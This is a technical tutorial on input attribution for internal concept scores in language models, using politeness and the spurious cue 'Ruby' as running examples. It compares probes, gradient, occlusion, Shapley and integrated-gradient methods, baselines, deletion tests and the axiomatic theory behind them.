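# Using input attribution to find which words trigger a learned concept in a language model

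## Concepts inside a language model and the words that trigger them

Input attribution is a way of explaining a number that a machine-learning model computes. It divides the number among the parts of the model's input, so that each part receives a share. For a language model, a neural network that reads and writes text, the parts are words or pieces of words. The number may be the model's output, such as the probability of the next word. It may also be a measurement that researchers make inside the model, for instance of how strongly a text evokes politeness. Take a request of the kind that programmers post on question-and-answer sites:

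> Thanks for tidying up the Ruby script. Could you please explain how the loop ends?

Most readers would call this text polite, and a measurement of politeness inside a model may also come out high. "Thanks" and "Could you please" are the obvious candidates for what raised it, but "Ruby", the name of a programming language, can raise it too. An attribution method can also highlight "Ruby" when that word didn't raise the measurement.

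### From words to a concept score

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("tidying" might become "tidy" and "ing"). The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, around 30 in some models and more than 80 in others. At every layer, the model computes one activation for each token, which is a list of typically several thousand numbers. A request of 20 tokens in a model with 32 layers therefore produces 640 activations.

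Within a layer, an operation called attention brings information from other tokens into a token's activation. In most current language models, a token's activation can depend only on that token and the ones before it. So the activation at "Could" may contain information from "Thanks" but not from "please", while the activation at the closing question mark may contain information from the whole request.

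A list of several thousand numbers is also a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. Much work on concepts rests on what researchers call the linear representation hypothesis: that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, as Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, explain in their account of the background. A concept vector *v* is such a direction at one layer. The concept score of an activation *h* is the dot product of the two, that is, the sum of the products of their matching entries:

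S = v · h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v_d h_d

where *d* is the length of the list. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, define the score of a single token in this way. The larger it is, the more closely the activation lines up with the concept.

A text has many activations at each layer, so the researcher has to choose which ones to use. Hazenoot and colleagues describe three common choices. The first uses the last token's activation, since that token comes after all the others. The second averages the activations over all tokens, which treats them equally but dilutes a signal that only a few of them carry. The third keeps the largest value that any token reaches for each entry in the list, which preserves a few strong signals but also outliers. With averaging, S is the mean of the token scores. With the last token, S is that token's score, and earlier tokens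 can influence it only through attention.

An activation map is easy to make by computing v · h at every token and colouring the text accordingly. It shows where a concept such as politeness can be read, but not which words triggered it. For example, the score may be high at "explain", a neutral word, because attention carried "Could you please" forward into it. To find the triggering words, input attribution has to work back from the score, either by following gradients or by removing words and recomputing the score.

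### Two ways to find the vector

*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) divides the search for a concept vector into three steps: collecting texts with and without the concept, choosing which token's activation to use, and running a procedure to find a vector that distinguishes the two sets.

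The simplest procedure is subtraction. Average the activations of the polite texts to get μ⁺, average those of the impolite texts to get μ⁻, and take

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) obtain a vector for impoliteness in this way. They prompt a model to write in a rude or hostile tone and then in the opposite one. A second model grades the results, and they keep only coherent passages that show the intended tone. They then average the activations over the words the model wrote in each tone and subtract one mean from the other. The vector represents rudeness in a model's own replies, which may differ from rudeness in a request written by someone else.

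The other common procedure trains a probe, a simple classifier that takes an activation and predicts a label. A logistic regression probe computes

P(polite | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + c))

and training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *c* until the predictions fit the labels. The weights then serve as the concept vector. As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out, subtraction uses only the centres of the two classes, whereas the classifier draws on every training example and can separate classes that their means separate badly.

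The two procedures can disagree, and a small idealised case shows why. Suppose an activation has just two ingredients:

h = p·a + r·b

Here *a* is the direction the model uses for politeness and *b* the direction it uses for talk about Ruby, both of length one, while *p* and *r* say how much of each a text contains. The score is then p(v·a) + r(v·b), and the second term is the unwanted one. Write Δp for the difference in average politeness between the two sets of training texts, and Δr for the difference in how much they talk about Ruby. Subtracting the means gives v = Δp·a + Δr·b, and so

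v·b = Δp(a·b) + Δr

Talk about Ruby thus affects the score in two ways. Δr is positive if the polite training texts mention Ruby more than the impolite ones, and a·b is positive if the two directions overlap in the model. With Δp = 2, Δr = 1 and a·b = 0.5, a unit of Ruby talk adds 2 to the score and a unit of politeness adds 2.5. Using matched pairs of texts, one polite and one impolite on the same topic, brings Δr to zero. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the advantage of paired data, because the subtraction cancels whatever the pair shares. In the example, a unit of Ruby talk still adds 1 because the directions overlap.

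If the topic varies a lot within both classes, a classifier can separate them better by tilting *w* until it is perpendicular to *b*, which removes the interference caused by the overlap. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes this tilt as a weakness of logistic regression, since the weights no longer point along the concept. In the example, they end up 30 degrees away from *a*. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) makes a similar point with simulated activations, and adds that classifier weights shift with the scaling of the data, the training settings and the random seed, particularly when there are few examples. How serious this weakness is seems to depend on the use, because the tilt helps measure politeness without interference from topic but misleads about which direction the model uses to represent politeness. The tilt also doesn't protect against a biased collection of texts. If nearly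 all the polite examples mention Ruby and the impolite ones do not, using *b* helps the classifier separate them.

### The Stanford politeness corpus

Any such vector reflects the idea of politeness held by whoever sorted the texts. For *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013) collected politeness judgements on requests from the talk pages where Wikipedia editors write to one another, and from comments on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites on subjects such as programming, gardening and cycling. Every request in the rated set has exactly two sentences, and the second ends with a question mark.

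Five people in the United States rated each of 4,353 requests from Wikipedia and 6,604 from Stack Exchange. They moved a slider between "very impolite" and "very polite", imagining that a co-worker had emailed them the request. The researchers put each rater's scores on a common scale and averaged the five scores for each request. The averages centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.7.

Raters agreed most often about the most and least polite requests. All five chose the same side of the slider for 62% of the Wikipedia requests in the least polite quarter and 51% in the most polite quarter, but only 8% and 3% in the two middle quarters. The researchers therefore used the top quarter as the polite class and the bottom quarter as the impolite class, and left out the rest. A probe trained on these two classes learns only from fairly clear cases, so its scores for requests in between are less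 trustworthy.

The corpus also comes with a list of twenty politeness strategies, which builds on the work of the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson. Software finds the strategies in the Wikipedia requests by matching grammatical patterns and word lists. A selection:

| Strategy | Example | Average rating of requests that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | "I really appreciate that…" | 0.87 |
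| "Please" in mid-sentence | "Could you please say more…" | 0.49 |
| "Could" or "would" | "Could/Would you…" | 0.47 |
| Greeting | "Hey, I just tried to…" | 0.43 |
| Hedge | "I suggest we start with…" | 0.14 |
| Direct question | "What is your native language?" | −0.27 |
| "Please" at the start | "Please do not remove warnings…" | −0.30 |

These figures describe whole requests, and polite writers combine strategies, so 0.49 is not what "please" contributes by itself. The two rows for "please" differ in where the word appears. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues suggest that in mid-sentence it accompanies indirect phrasing such as "Could you", while at the start it usually introduces an order and can sound insincere. An attribution gives each token one share for one text, so a positive share for "please" in one request and a negative share in another may both be correct.

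### Spurious cues

A spurious cue is a feature of the text that is correlated with a concept in the data but isn't part of the concept. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) gives an example from restaurant reviews. If the reviewers like pizza, then "pizza" and "amazing" both predict a favourable review. But "the pizza was amazing" stays favourable when "pizza" is changed to "movie", and not when "amazing" is changed to "greasy", so "pizza" is the spurious cue.

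Requests on Stack Exchange contain similar cues. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues used a classifier to estimate politeness in several programming communities on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.59 for Ruby and 0.47 for Python. In such data "Ruby" is mild evidence of politeness, but replacing it with "Python" doesn't make a request ruder. Forum conventions can have the same effect. By the same estimates, people who had asked a question wrote more politely in the discussion below it than the people answering them. A phrase like "your answer", which askers naturally use, could therefore correlate with politeness without being polite itself. Every rated request in this corpus ends with a question mark, so the question mark can't separate the two classes. It could become a cue if someone compared these requests with rude statements from elsewhere.

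Some researchers use the word "spurious" more broadly. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) measures two things about a feature. Its probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature changes the label, in a text that has both the feature and the label. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that inserting the feature into a text with neither produces the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. A word like "not" scores high on necessity but low on sufficiency, because its effect depends on the rest of the sentence. The paper calls both kinds of feature spurious. By its measures, "Ruby" resembles the director's name, and "please" is closer to "not". A model that ignored "please" would be making a mistake, so only "Ruby" is a spurious cue in the narrower sense.

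Corpus statistics alone cannot determine which words express politeness and which are only spuriously correlated with it. Eisenstein argues that spuriousness has no useful definition without knowledge of the subject, which in this case is how people use words when they are being polite.

### Three places where things go wrong

Suppose attribution assigns "Ruby" a large share of the politeness score for the opening request. The error may come from the probe, the model or the attribution method.

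The error comes from the probe if the probe learned the cue from its training texts. The Δr in the example above arose this way, because the polite texts mentioned Ruby more often and the vector included that difference. The model may represent politeness and Ruby separately, and a better-balanced set of texts would yield a better vector.

The problem is in the model if the model merges the cue with the concept. Then *a* and *b* overlap, perhaps because the model's training text was polite wherever it discussed Ruby. Balancing the probe data does not remove the overlap. A classifier can sometimes work around it, but if *a* and *b* coincide, every vector that responds to politeness also responds to Ruby.

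Alternatively, the attribution method may be at fault. It may highlight "Ruby" only because of how it divides the score, even though the score would have been the same with "Python" in its place. The method can also give "Ruby" no share when the score does depend on it, which is harder to notice.

Tests of attributions differ in which of these faults they can detect. Replacing "Ruby" with "Python" and running the model again can expose a false highlight. But if the score changes, the cause could be either a biased probe or a model that merges the two ideas. Training a new probe on matched pairs or tracing the computation inside the model helps distinguish these causes. Asking people which words sound polite will show that "Ruby" looks out of place, but not which fault caused the highlight.

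### Faithful and plausible attributions

An attribution is faithful if it highlights the words the model relied on, and plausible if it highlights the words a person would choose. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, draw this distinction and insist on testing the two properties separately. Suppose replacing "Ruby" with "Python" sharply lowers the politeness score. A map that highlights only "Thanks" and "Could you please" is then plausible but unfaithful, while one that also highlights "Ruby" looks odd but is more faithful. A reader who saw only the first map would have no reason to suspect the probe. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, likewise warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide a language model's reliance on spurious correlations.

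Human approval of an explanation is therefore not evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg reason that people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Usefulness is not evidence either, which they illustrate with an imagined system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

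For a concept score, faithfulness means faithfulness to S, so an attribution can correctly identify "Ruby" as raising S even if the vector behind S is a poor measure of politeness. Faithfulness can also be a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to lose some information about the computation it summarises, and they propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input.

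## How a concept score is divided among the words

To divide a politeness score among the words of the opening request, a researcher has to choose which number to explain, which layer and token position to take it from, which baseline to compare it with, and which method to use. Each choice can change which words get the largest shares. Finally, the researcher merges the shares of word pieces into shares for whole words.

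### Which number to explain

Much attribution work on language models explains the model's output. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses the log-probability of a whole answer. If the prompt is x and the answer consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the number to explain is

log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, instead explain a difference between two answers:

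log P(preferred answer | x) − log P(other answer | x)

A word then has a positive share if it moves the model towards the preferred answer.

Neither number measures how polite the request is. If the model replies "The loop ends when…", "loop" and "ends" presumably made this reply probable, and "please" may hardly matter. The exact wording of the reply also matters, since the same explanation in other words has a different probability.

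ConceptX, a method by Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025), in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, avoids the dependence on wording by explaining the meaning of the whole answer. A separate small model E turns texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the number to explain is

cos(E(answer), E(target))

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The target can be the model's original answer, a reference text, or a single word such as "harmful". ConceptX picks out the content words of the prompt, runs the model on many versions in which some of them are missing, and gives each word the average similarity with it minus the average without it. In some variants a neutral word or an antonym fills the gap, so that the sentence stays grammatical.

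Amara and colleagues tested this on 240 instructions that tended to provoke stereotyped answers and ended in "You are a woman" or "You are a man". With each of three models, ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in over half the cases. TokenSHAP, a similar method that ranks all tokens, did so in fewer than 10%. Part of this gap probably arises because ConceptX ranks fewer words, so fewer can place ahead of the gender word.

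Leaving out function words can also mean missing words that affect the result. In a test on film reviews, Amara and colleagues removed the top-ranked word and measured how much the probability of the sentence's sentiment changed. For the model Gemma-3-4B, the average change was 0.333 when TokenSHAP chose the word and at most 0.297 when ConceptX did. They attribute this to that model's reliance on words like "not" and "without". For Mistral-7B, ConceptX produced a slightly larger change than TokenSHAP (0.253 against 0.236). Explanations of politeness would suffer from the same omission, because "could" and "would" are auxiliary verbs. And with "polite" as the target word, ConceptX would explain the tone of the model's reply, which may differ from the tone of the request.

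The internal concept score S = v · h measures the request itself rather than the model's next word. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neutral report that quotes a toxic remark. The model may continue with the harmless word "removed", and an explanation of that word need not show how the model recognised the remark as toxic.

Researchers tested how far the explanation of a probe's score overlaps with the explanation of the next token by tracing both back to sparse features and then switching features off. In the model Gemma-2-2B, switching off the features that mattered only for the toxicity score lowered it from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Switching off those that mattered only for the next token changed that token every time and left the score at 101.8. Switching off the features that mattered for both lowered the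 score to 36.5 and changed the token in 38% of cases. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where switching off the features specific to the score changed the next token in a quarter of cases. Attributing the output is therefore a poor substitute for attributing the concept score, at least for concepts like toxicity.

### Which layer and position

Palit and colleagues measure the score at the layer where its average over positive examples rises most from one layer to the next. In Gemma-2-2B this is layer 22 for toxicity and layer 14 for truthfulness, so a layer that suits one concept may be too early for another.

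Nguyen and colleagues measure the score at the last token. At an earlier token, the words after it cannot have any share in the score, so "please" has no share in the score at "Could". If the researcher averages the score over all positions, each word's share is the mean of its shares in the scores at every token. This can favour early words, since "Thanks" can influence the score at all positions and the closing question mark can influence only the score at its own.

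Attention is also the reason that an activation map is not an attribution. In each layer, it works through several parallel units called heads. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, write what one head adds to the activation at position t as

W · [A(t,1)V(1) + A(t,2)V(2) + … + A(t,t)V(t)]

Here V(j) is a list of numbers that the head computes from the activation at position j, A(t,j) is the weight that position t gives to position j, and W is a matrix that converts the result back into the format of an activation. The dot product with a concept vector splits in the same way, so the part of the score at t that comes from position j through this head is

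A(t,j) · (v · W V(j))

Suppose that attention in one layer adds 3 to the politeness score at "explain", of which 1.4 comes from the position of "please", 1.1 from "Could", 0.3 from "you" and 0.2 from "explain" itself. An activation map shows the whole 3 at "explain". This is enough to detect politeness somewhere in the text, and Goldberg and colleagues use the highest-scoring tokens to do so.

Popovič and Färber's experiments suggest that such transfers are large. They trained probes to recognise relations such as parent and child, and read the activations just before the model wrote the second of two names. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe chose correctly among five relations 91% of the time when it could use what the heads had brought in from all positions, but only 65% of the time when it could use only what came from the end of the first name.

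Splitting the score by position only partly attributes it to words, because V(j) depends on the activation at j, which already contains information from earlier tokens. The 1.4 from the position of "please" may therefore be partly due to "Thanks". Popovič and Färber also caution that their scores explain the probe's decision and not the computation inside the language model.

### The methods

Every token enters the first layer as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Here xᵢ is the embedding of token i, x is the whole text, and S(x) is the text's concept score. A prime marks the baseline, so x′ᵢ is the embedding that represents the absence of token i.

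The simplest method takes the gradient of the score, which measures how fast S changes when each number in the embedding changes slightly. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, reduce it to one number per token by taking its length:

gradient: ‖∂S/∂xᵢ‖

A length is never negative, so it cannot distinguish a word that raises politeness from one that lowers it. Multiplying by the embedding keeps the sign:

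gradient times input: xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

This method implicitly compares the input with a baseline of zeros, as Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017).

Both formulas use the gradient only at the real text. Integrated gradients, introduced by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages it along a straight path from the baseline to the text:

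integrated gradients: (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, all the embeddings move together from their baseline values to their real ones. The shares add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness.

A computer replaces the integral with an average over many steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking the sum each time. For example, if the shares add up to 2.1 but the score differs from the baseline's by 3, there are too few steps.

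Other methods need no gradients, only repeated runs of the model. Occlusion removes or masks one token at a time:

occlusion: S(x) − S(x without token i)

Shapley values come from game theory. Imagine adding the words to the baseline one by one and noting how much each raises the score when it arrives. The Shapley value of a word is its average gain over all possible orders:

Shapley value: Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] · [ S(T and i) − S(T) ]

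The sum runs over every set T of words that leaves out word i. Here |T| is the number of words in T, n is the number of words in the text, and S(T) is the score when only the words in T are present. A request of 20 tokens has about a million combinations of tokens, so software uses a random sample of them.

LIME (short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) also starts from many copies of the text with random words masked. As Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a lesson from a course on interpretability, describes it, the method then fits a weighted linear formula to the scores. That is, it looks for the numbers w that minimise

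LIME: Σ_z π(z) · [ S(z) − w₀ − w₁z₁ − … − wₙzₙ ]²

where zᵢ is 1 if word i is present in copy z and 0 if it is masked, and π(z) gives more weight to copies that are close to the original. The share of word i is wᵢ.

### Two worked examples

Two invented scores show how much the methods' results can differ. In both, a = 1 means "thanks" is present, b = 1 means "please" is present, and the baseline is a = b = 0. Each word is represented by a single number here, whereas a real embedding has thousands.

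The first score is S = min(a + b, 1). One polite word is enough to reach the maximum, and a second adds nothing. Shrikumar and colleagues use a small network with this behaviour to show that gradients and occlusion can both miss important inputs. When both words are present, a + b is 2, where S is flat, so the gradient is 0 for each word. Occlusion also gives 0, because removing either word leaves S at 1. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path where a and b both equal α. The gradient is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so each word gets 0.5. Shapley values are also 0.5 each, because the word added first gains 1, the other gains 0, and each word comes first in half of the orderings.

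The second score is S = a + b + ab, where the two words reinforce each other. It is 3 when both words are present and 1 when only one is. Occlusion gives each word 3 − 1 = 2, for a total of 4. The gradient with respect to a is 1 + b, which is also 2 at the real text. Along the path, the gradient is 1 + α, which averages to 1.5. Each word's Shapley value is also 1.5, the average of the 1 it adds when it comes first and the 2 it adds when it comes second.

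| Method | Share of each word, S = min(a + b, 1) | Share of each word, S = a + b + ab |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, with or without multiplying by the input | 0 | 2 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| LIME (weight halved for each missing word) | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| Total to divide | 1 | 3 |

In the first example, occlusion gives each word a zero, which correctly predicts that deleting either word alone leaves the score unchanged. Deleting both words brings the score to 0, so occlusion's zeros don't mean that neither word triggers politeness. The shares of 0.5 show that the two words together account for the score, but they don't predict the effect of deleting only one.

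In the second example, occlusion correctly gives 2 as the amount of politeness the request would lose without "please". Adding the two words' occlusion scores would count the bonus of 1 twice, because each score includes it and the words produce it only together. Integrated gradients and Shapley values split the bonus evenly, so their scores add up to the correct total but mispredict the effect of deleting one word. None of the methods reports the bonus separately, but a gap between the sum of the occlusion scores and the total indicates some interaction. Here the gap is 4 − 3 = 1.

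LIME's scores depend on how much weight it gives each text. If all four combinations of the two words counted equally, the scores would be 0.5 and 1.5. Giving more weight to texts close to the original moves the scores towards those from occlusion.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also divide the same score differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients assigns the whole score of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is always the smaller of the two along the straight path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because neither raises the score without the other. The researchers call a preference for one answer over the other somewhat subjective.

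### Which baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues ask for a baseline that carries no signal and has a score close to zero. For text, they recommend all-zero embeddings. No real token has such an embedding, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, which makes zero the limiting case of an unimportant word. Other common baselines are padding tokens (which fill up short texts so that a model can process several at once), mask tokens (which mark a hidden word), the average embedding, and a neutral text.

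A near-zero baseline score is a natural requirement for a classifier whose output runs from 0 to 1, but a concept score is a dot product and can be far from zero even for a blank text. If the request scores 8 and the baseline scores 5, the words' shares add up to only 3, and a reader needs both scores to understand them.

Researchers disagree about which baseline is best. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) favours mask tokens because they bring the model's output closer to zero. The output was 0.05 with masks and 0.80 with padding for texts of 25 tokens, and 0.07 and 1.12 for texts of 100 tokens. But Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, found masks slightly worse than zeros, padding or the average embedding. The model they explained scores texts for agency, the expression of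 goals and the will to achieve them. Like politeness, agency varies by degree and depends on phrasing. They judged each baseline mainly by how much the agency score changed when they removed the highlighted words. The differences were small, and they chose zeros.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that the answer depends on how the model was trained. Their Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked tokens. For each block of text, training picks a masking rate at random between 0 and 1, so the model practises on everything from complete blocks to blocks that are entirely masked. The mask embedding thereby comes to mean "no information at this position". Steerling's input attribution is integrated gradients with this embedding as the baseline, applied to the score of an output token:

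(1/m) · Σₛ (xᵢ − x_mask) · ∂(output score)/∂x, taken at x_mask + (s/m)(xᵢ − x_mask), for s = 1 to m

Models that only predict the next token have no embedding with this meaning, and their response to zeros or padding is an extrapolation from training data that didn't include such inputs. The same baseline could be used for a concept score.

This may also explain why masks did poorly for Aghababaei and colleagues. Their model was built on RoBERTa, which was trained on text with only a small fraction of the words masked. A text made up entirely of masks therefore differs from RoBERTa's training data but resembles Steerling's.

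The argument is stronger for occlusion than for integrated gradients. Replacing "please" with a mask gives Steerling the kind of input it was trained on, but the path of integrated gradients runs through mixtures such as 40% "please" and 60% mask, which are neither tokens nor masks. Madsen and colleagues define input attribution as the change in the output when a mask replaces a token, and then compute integrated gradients. The example with a + b + ab shows that this change can differ from the integrated gradients score when words interact. A model trained to fill gaps may also predict from "Could you … explain" that the missing word is "please", in which case masking removes only part of the word's influence.

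Another approach compares the word with others that could replace it. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the token's position but lets the token be any in the vocabulary. For a concept score, one could average S over the words that plausibly fit the gap and subtract this average from the real score. "Ruby" would then have a share only if it raised politeness more than words like "Python", "Perl" and "shell" did on average. With zeros as the baseline, its share could also include whatever any programming language would contribute.

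Using a single neutral text as the baseline, such as a plain version of the request without its courtesies, can hide the spurious cue that the researcher is looking for. The first factor in integrated gradients is xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero for any token that is the same in both texts. If the neutral version still contains "Ruby" at the same position, "Ruby" gets a share of exactly zero, however much the score depends on it. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline by asking what one wants to measure differences against, and sometimes averaging over several baselines.

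### From word pieces to words

Gradient methods produce one number for each entry of a token's embedding. Nguyen and colleagues add these numbers to get one signed score per token. Aghababaei and colleagues then add the scores of each word's tokens, such as the three pieces into which their model splits "unmotivated". Adding token scores doesn't change the total for integrated gradients or Shapley values. For occlusion, it's safer to remove all of a word's pieces at once. If two pieces behaved like a and b in the second example, their separate shares would add up to 4, but removing the whole word would lower the score by only 3.

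Aghababaei and colleagues also tidy the result for display. They set to zero any share whose sign is opposite to the text's overall score, merge a negation with the word it negates ("not lazy" appears as a unit), leave punctuation uncoloured and hide shares below the average. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* similarly excludes punctuation and formatting marks from its attributions.

Leaving punctuation and negative shares out of the map makes it easier to read, but can remove evidence of a fault. If a probe had learned to treat question marks as polite, a map without punctuation would not show it. A map without negative shares would not show that an opening "Please" had lowered the score of an otherwise polite request. The full set of shares is therefore better for finding spurious cues.

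### Insertion and deletion scores

A common way to test an attribution is to remove words in order of their shares, highest first, and compute the concept score after each removal. The faster it falls, the better the deletion score of the attribution. The insertion score works the other way round: it starts from the baseline, restores the words in the same order, and rewards a fast rise. Aghababaei and colleagues use two related measures for a fraction f of the words:

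comprehensiveness: | S(x) − S(x without the top fraction f) |

sufficiency: | S(x) − S(only the top fraction f) |

Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better. On four collections of texts, integrated gradients did better on both measures than DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP, but it took about ten times as long, at 0.45 seconds for a short text.

These tests can give a good ranking and a bad one the same result. With S = min(a + b, 1), for example, the score stays at 1 after one word is removed and falls to 0 after both are removed, whichever goes first.

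A more general weakness is that the altered texts may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Removing "Could" from the example leaves "you please explain how the loop ends?", which is both less polite and ungrammatical. If the politeness score drops, either the lost politeness or the broken grammar could be the cause.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how often this happens, using film reviews and the model Gemma-2b. They counted an altered review as unfamiliar if the model gave it a lower probability than it gave 99% of the original reviews. In a version of the model trained to follow instructions, replacing the highlighted words with mask tokens made between 93% and 99% of reviews unfamiliar. Deleting the words made 20% to 81% unfamiliar, depending on the attribution method used. In a version fine-tuned to classify these reviews, the figures were below 3%. Fine-tuning seems to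 make a model less sensitive to damaged text.

The choice of replacement also affected which attribution methods looked best. For the fine-tuned version, the methods' rankings largely agreed whether the researchers deleted words, masked them or blocked attention to them. For the instruction-following version, the rankings agreed only when a second language model filled the gaps with fluent text. The instruction-following version is the more relevant case because researchers usually compute concept scores in a general-purpose model. A deletion score from such a model partly measures how the model reacts to damaged text.

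The test with fluent replacements measures how many of the highlighted tokens the second model has to rewrite before the classification changes. On film reviews and the fine-tuned version, it had to rewrite 32% to 36% of the tokens when they were chosen by the length of the gradient, and 44% to 46% when they were chosen at random. Integrated gradients did no better than random choice, also at 44% to 46%. They did well in Aghababaei and colleagues' tests, but those tests used 300 steps and did not include plain gradients in the comparison. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five steps, far fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, so the poor result may come from a rough approximation of the integral as much as from the method itself.

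## What theory guarantees and what it rules out

A poor deletion score can come from the damaged text, the model or the attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separates these causes, so they wrote down axioms, which are properties that any reasonable attribution method should have. They then looked for a method that provably has them.

### The axioms

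For a concept score, the main axioms are:

- Sensitivity: if the text and the baseline differ in one token and have different scores, that token has a non-zero share.
- Dummy: if the score does not depend on a token at all, the token's share is zero.
- Implementation invariance: two models that compute the same score for every input produce the same shares, whatever their internal design.
- Linearity: the shares for a weighted sum of two scores are the same weighted sum of the shares for each.
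- Symmetry: two tokens have equal shares if swapping them never changes the score and their values match, both in the text and in the baseline.
- Completeness: the shares add up to S(x) − S(x′).

Integrated gradients satisfies all six. Plain gradients violate sensitivity because they are zero wherever the score has levelled off, as in the earlier example of min(a + b, 1).

Linearity would be useful for finding spurious cues. In the earlier example, subtracting the means gave v = 2a + b, where *a* is the direction for politeness and *b* is the direction for talk about Ruby. By linearity, the share of "Ruby" in S is exactly twice its share in a · h plus its share in b · h. A researcher who knew both directions could work out how much of the highlight on "Ruby" comes from each.

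Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) be the score at a point on the straight path from the baseline to the text:

g(α) = S(x′ + α(x − x′))

By the chain rule, its slope is a sum over the tokens:

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂S/∂xᵢ

Integrating the slope from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is S(x) − S(x′). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives the tokens' integrated gradients, so these must add up to S(x) − S(x′). Shapley values also add up to the whole change in score. If the words are added one at a time, their gains sum to that change whatever the order, so averaging over all orders keeps the same total.

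The axioms narrow the choice of method but leave more than one option. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, which implies that only methods that integrate gradients along a path from the baseline to the text, or average over several such paths, satisfy dummy, linearity, completeness and implementation invariance together. The straight line is the only single path that also guarantees symmetry. Shapley values, which average over paths that switch on one token at a time, are symmetric too. The straight-line method and Shapley values therefore both satisfy all five axioms, but they can divide the same score differently, as they do for min(x₁, x₂).

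### A correct total does not make the shares correct

Completeness constrains only the sum of the shares, so it would still hold if you added 1 to the share of "Ruby" and subtracted 1 from the share of "please".

Different paths can divide the same score differently between words. Suppose the score is S = a + b + ab, where a and b go from 0 to 1 as "thanks" and "please" are switched on. A path that switches on "thanks" first attributes 1 to "thanks" and 2 to "please", while the straight path attributes 1.5 to each, and the total is 3 on both paths.

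The shares can be useful even when their total is wrong. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, computed integrated gradients for output tokens of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The selection of sub-networks can change abruptly along the integration path, and these jumps change the score without appearing in any gradient. The median gap between the sum of the shares and the correct total was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Holding the selection fixed reduced the gap at 200 steps to 17%. Yet deleting tokens in order of their shares worked better than a random order for 91% of the explained tokens, and the size of the gap was only weakly related to how well the ranking performed.

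### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies what a user can infer from a share about the model's behaviour near the actual input. Even with only one feature, the share does not determine that behaviour. Suppose the score S depends only on t, which measures how strongly "Ruby" is present, with t = 0 at the baseline and t = 1 in the real text. Completeness then forces the share of "Ruby" to be S(1) − S(0). If S(0) = 0 and S(1) = 2, the share is 2 however the score changed in between. The score may have risen steadily, so that more "Ruby" would raise it further. It may have reached 2 halfway and stayed there, so that small changes to "Ruby" make no difference. Or it may have risen to 3 and be falling at t = 1, so that slightly more "Ruby" would lower it.

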